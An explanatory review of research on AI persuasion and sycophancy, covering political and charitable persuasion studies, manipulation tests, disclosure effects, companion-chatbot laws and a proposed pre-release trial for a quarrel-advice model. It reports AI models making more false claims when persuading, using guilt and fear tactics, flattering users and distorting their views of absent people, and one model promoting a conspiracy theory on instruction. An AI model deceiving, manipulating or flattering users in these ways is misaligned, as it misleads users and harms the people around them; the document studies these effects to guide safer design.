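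The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims, which fits the debunking experiments. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. The errors in persuasive conversations may be a by-product of making so many claims. Even so, the researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive feature would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

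Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people about candidates in real elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 people in the American experiment talked to an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, knowing it would try to persuade them. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), the conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed that candidate. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten.

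The researchers had told the AI to stick to facts, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it supported candidates on the right. The same instruction can therefore produce less accurate arguments for one side than for the other.

### How long persuasion lasts, and whether people act on it

Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect in their study remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after the same interval. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI shifted political attitudes by 12.9 points on the day, of which 1.9 points, or about 15%, remained five to ten months later. By then, the effect of human persuaders, who included champion debaters, was undetectable.

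That project also measured charitable giving. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than a comparison group, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. When participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the comparison group. AI can evidently get people to give, but this experiment found no evidence that one conversation makes them more generous in the long run.

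Changes in attitude also poorly predict what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the AI to use information almost tripled its effect on support for the petition (0.20 SD against 0.07) but made no clear difference to signing.

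Hackenburg and colleagues report no correlation between how much each version of the AI changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, a developer who chose between two models by their effect on attitudes alone could easily pick the one that changes behaviour less.

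### Choosing the goal and keeping to the truth

Training a model on users' approval rewards it for taking their side. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) shows why this is risky in personal matters. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for this, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, but fewer when they appeared to have acted on distorted advice.

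A Claude model made these classifications, which were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The ratings still suggest that people's approval during a chat can be at odds with their satisfaction with its consequences.

The alternative is to train a model on what happens after the chat. A few weeks after a user seeks advice about a quarrel, developers could ask the other person how the user has treated them, and reward the model for advice that led to better treatment. None of the trials described here has trained a model this way. Such reports would be slow and expensive to collect, and the model might learn to push users to apologise even when they are the ones owed an apology. Developers would therefore also have to ask users whether they felt fairly treated.

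Developers have to make the model truthful, because users are bad at noticing when it isn't. In the comparison with expert persuaders, how strongly people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). When a user describes a quarrel, the AI can at least be truthful about what it doesn't know, for example by pointing out that it has heard only one account.

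A model may lose little persuasiveness if it gives up manipulative tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. On questions of public policy, telling the model to use tactics such as guilt and fear raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more effective. Results elsewhere were mixed, and the same instruction made the model more effective on some measures in finance and health.

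### Disclosing who is talking and why

As in the debunking experiments, an AI label alone does not seem to make an argument less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) randomly varied what 1,500 UK adults learned about a campaign's chatbot before talking to it. Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim.

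The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Participants did learn something new from the instructions, which could also have put them off by revealing a plan to deceive. An honest statement of purpose might therefore weaken persuasion less.

A general warning had a similar effect in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 people, some participants read that developers and others can prompt AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their political attitudes by about half. It did not significantly lower their trust in AI, and telling them which side the AI would argue for did not clearly add to the effect.

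These results seem to conflict with the finding that warnings about sycophancy don't work. The likely explanation is that people want to resist someone who argues against them but have less reason to resist someone who agrees. Disclosure may therefore protect users from an AI that tries to persuade them, but do little to protect the other person in a quarrel when the AI sides with the user.

In *Just the Facts*, warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. This may reassure well-meaning developers who worry that disclosure would weaken a helpful model too. A warning may reduce the effect of strong evidence less than that of a policy argument, where both sides have reasonable points. Researchers have yet to test whether disclosure makes people less likely to follow advice to apologise or make contact.

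### Warmth, the absent person and other company

In the month-long trial that compared levels of warmth, moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment but no measurable benefit to users' relationships. Engagement is therefore a poor basis for choosing how warm to make a chatbot. Warmth also made the model in that trial more sycophantic, so a fair test would vary warmth while keeping constant how approving the model is of users. No long trial has done this and also measured how users treated other people.

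An AI adviser can bring in an absent person's perspective by asking the user what that person would say happened, or by describing several ways they might have felt. *Who's in Charge?* found that potential distortions most often concerned the thoughts and feelings of people outside the conversation. For example, the AI might declare that a user's partner "is clearly a narcissist". A kinder guess would have no more evidence behind it, so the AI should present it as a guess. Cheng and colleagues found that the other person's perspective was missing from approving replies, but nobody has yet shown that restoring it would change what users do.

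The case for sending users to other people is now slightly stronger. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI for two weeks and compared them with 319 others. Those who stopped became 0.10 SD less lonely and reported more social interaction. Unlike the year-long surveys, this is randomised evidence that using AI can reduce contact with other people.

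The effect on loneliness was very small, and participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for a study about its social effects may make more effort to see friends, or notice it more when they do. The trial was also about AI use in general rather than companion chatbots. A chatbot that suggests ringing a friend might not produce the same benefit, because the user is still spending time with the chatbot. Neither this trial nor the trial of the student well-being app could show whether it would.

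Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days, and found that this could change how willing they said they were to ask other people for advice. Developers should measure this willingness as well as contact with friends, because someone may see friends as often as before but stop confiding in them.

### Who decides what counts as prosocial

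In all these choices, the developer assumes that it knows which attitudes and acts are good for people. Many people would agree that fewer antisemitic beliefs are an improvement, but it is less obvious that a user should forgive a brother, feel warmer towards a political party or give more to charity. A company that made millions of users slightly more forgiving would have great influence over private life, and some of those users would be forgiving people who mistreat them. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about politics, where companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

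One reply is that users can consent. Someone who asks for help to understand her brother has chosen that goal, much as she would by going to a mediator. The argument works well for coaching and for practice with an opponent. It is weaker if consent is buried in the terms of service, or if the company decides that a user who wanted help with an angry email needs to calm down. The brother has not consented, although he has less reason to object if the conversation helps his sister understand him than if it blames him in his absence.

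The company could also limit the AI to pointing out what users have overlooked and leaving the decision to them. But the AI can still steer people by choosing which facts to mention, as the conspiracy experiment with accurate claims showed. If it mentions only the reasons to reconcile, it favours reconciliation. This approach is more convincing if the AI also gives the reasons not to reconcile, especially where there are signs of fear or control.

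A model should also treat both sides equally. Developers can check this by describing the same quarrel from each person's point of view, or by reversing the parties in a political question, and comparing the replies. The model should apply the same standard of evidence to both sides, which doesn't require it to judge conspiracy theories true as often as false. The arguments for right-wing candidates were less accurate, which shows that developers have to check the replies as well as whether the instructions are even-handed.

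These safeguards deal with much of the objection when the user has a specific request. They are weakest when a company wants its model to improve people who have not asked for it. In that situation, there is a good case for the narrower aim of not making users treat others worse.

### What developers and laws require

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out flattery and reflexive agreement. A section on users' real-world ties, added in late 2025, discourages replies that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The Model Spec also bars the model from steering users towards its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

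Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats flattery similarly. Claude may give emotional support but should show that it cares about the user having other sources of support. The constitution gives more detail on manipulation and which means of influence are acceptable. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them.

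Google DeepMind has treated manipulation partly as a dangerous capability to measure before release. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues say their experiments were the basis for the manipulation results published with Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike a written rule, this approach tests effects on people, but the experiments measured users' own beliefs and choices rather than how they treated others.

Published rules do not guarantee how a model will behave. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to promote the conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations. A company could also comply with every rule about flattery and reliance without finding out how its model affects users' friends and families.

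The laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and immediate danger. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that the chatbot is not human | At the start and at least every three hours | When a reasonable person could be misled |
| Users who express suicidal thoughts | Operator must have a procedure, including referral to crisis services | Operator must have a procedure, including referral to crisis services |
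| Extra rules for users known to be minors | None | Reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content |

An early draft of the Californian law would also have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Article 5 bans certain manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An AI that made many users a little less willing to apologise would probably break neither rule.

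Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that telling people they are talking to an AI will not protect them from persuasion. This counts less against the American laws, which have other aims. The experiment lasted only minutes, so it cannot show whether a reminder every three hours would get someone to stop chatting and go to bed.

### A test before release

Suppose a company has trained a new model for advice on quarrels to be less approving and to consider the absent person. Before releasing it, the company should test whether users treat that person any better. It could recruit adults who have recently had a fairly minor quarrel, provided the other person also agrees to take part, and exclude anyone who reports violence, threats or fear. Requiring both people to agree would leave out some of the most bitter quarrels, so the results would apply mainly to milder ones.

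Researchers would randomly assign the participants to four groups:

| Group | What a comparison with the new model would show |
|---|---|
| New model | |
| Current model | Whether the company should replace one with the other |
| Written guide to handling quarrels, read for the same time | Whether talking to the new model adds anything to good advice |
| No help until the trial ends | Whether the new model is better than leaving people alone |

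The last two groups would also have to agree not to discuss the quarrel with any other chatbot. Some participants would do it anyway, so the researchers should ask at the end whether they did.

After the first session, each participant would write a message to the other person and decide whether the researchers should send it. Sending a message is a real act, unlike writing an apology only for an experiment. But it could make things worse, so the main outcome should come from the other person. Before the trial, after two weeks and after three months, that person would rate how well the participant had treated them over the previous two weeks and report any apology, visit or offer of help. They would not know which group the participant was in. Participants would keep short diaries of time spent with other people and say whether they had felt pushed to make up.

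The company should base its release decision on the three-month rating, because much of an immediate effect may disappear. It also has to decide in advance how much harm it would accept. One reasonable limit is 0.10 SD, half the fall in social satisfaction that an approving AI caused over three weeks. The trial should be large enough to rule out harm greater than that.

The earlier formula gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect. For a 90% chance, which is what Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues aimed for, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the constant rises from 15.7 to about 21. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for the first gives:

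people per group = 21 × (1 − 0.5²) ÷ 0.10² = 1,575

If 60% of the other parties answer after three months, the company must recruit 1,575 ÷ 0.6 = 2,625 pairs per group, or 10,500 pairs in all. Google DeepMind's manipulation test had about that many individuals, and pairs are much harder to recruit. A smaller company could start by comparing only the new and current models, which would halve the total but wouldn't show whether either is better than no AI.

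With 1,575 pairs per group at the end, the margin of error would be about ±0.06 SD. If the other person's rating were 0.02 SD higher with the new model than with the current one, the plausible range would be −0.04 to +0.08, and the model would pass. If it were 0.05 SD lower, the range would be −0.11 to +0.01. The model should then fail, even though the difference would not be statistically significant, because the trial would not have ruled out harm beyond the limit.

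The company should publish its reasons for stopping a release before it collects any data. They could be:

| Measure | Stop the release if |
|---|---|
| Other person's rating after three months | The plausible range includes a fall of more than 0.10 SD compared with the current model |
| Time with other people | The plausible range includes a fall of more than 0.10 SD compared with no help |
| The same quarrel told from both sides | The new model clears both people more often than the current one does |
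| Accuracy | It makes more false claims than the current model, or promotes falsehoods when told to |
| Pressure to reconcile | Any participant comes to serious harm after the model urges contact, until independent reviewers have examined the case |

Higher user ratings should not offset any of these results. A harmless model would have a 90% chance of passing each of the first two tests, and about an 81% chance of passing both if the tests were independent. The company would therefore sometimes hold back a harmless model, and would need a larger trial to find out whether a model it held back was harmless.

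A model that passes a test in one country should still be tested in others. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found that the same model's effects in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, and what counts as a proper apology may vary at least as much.
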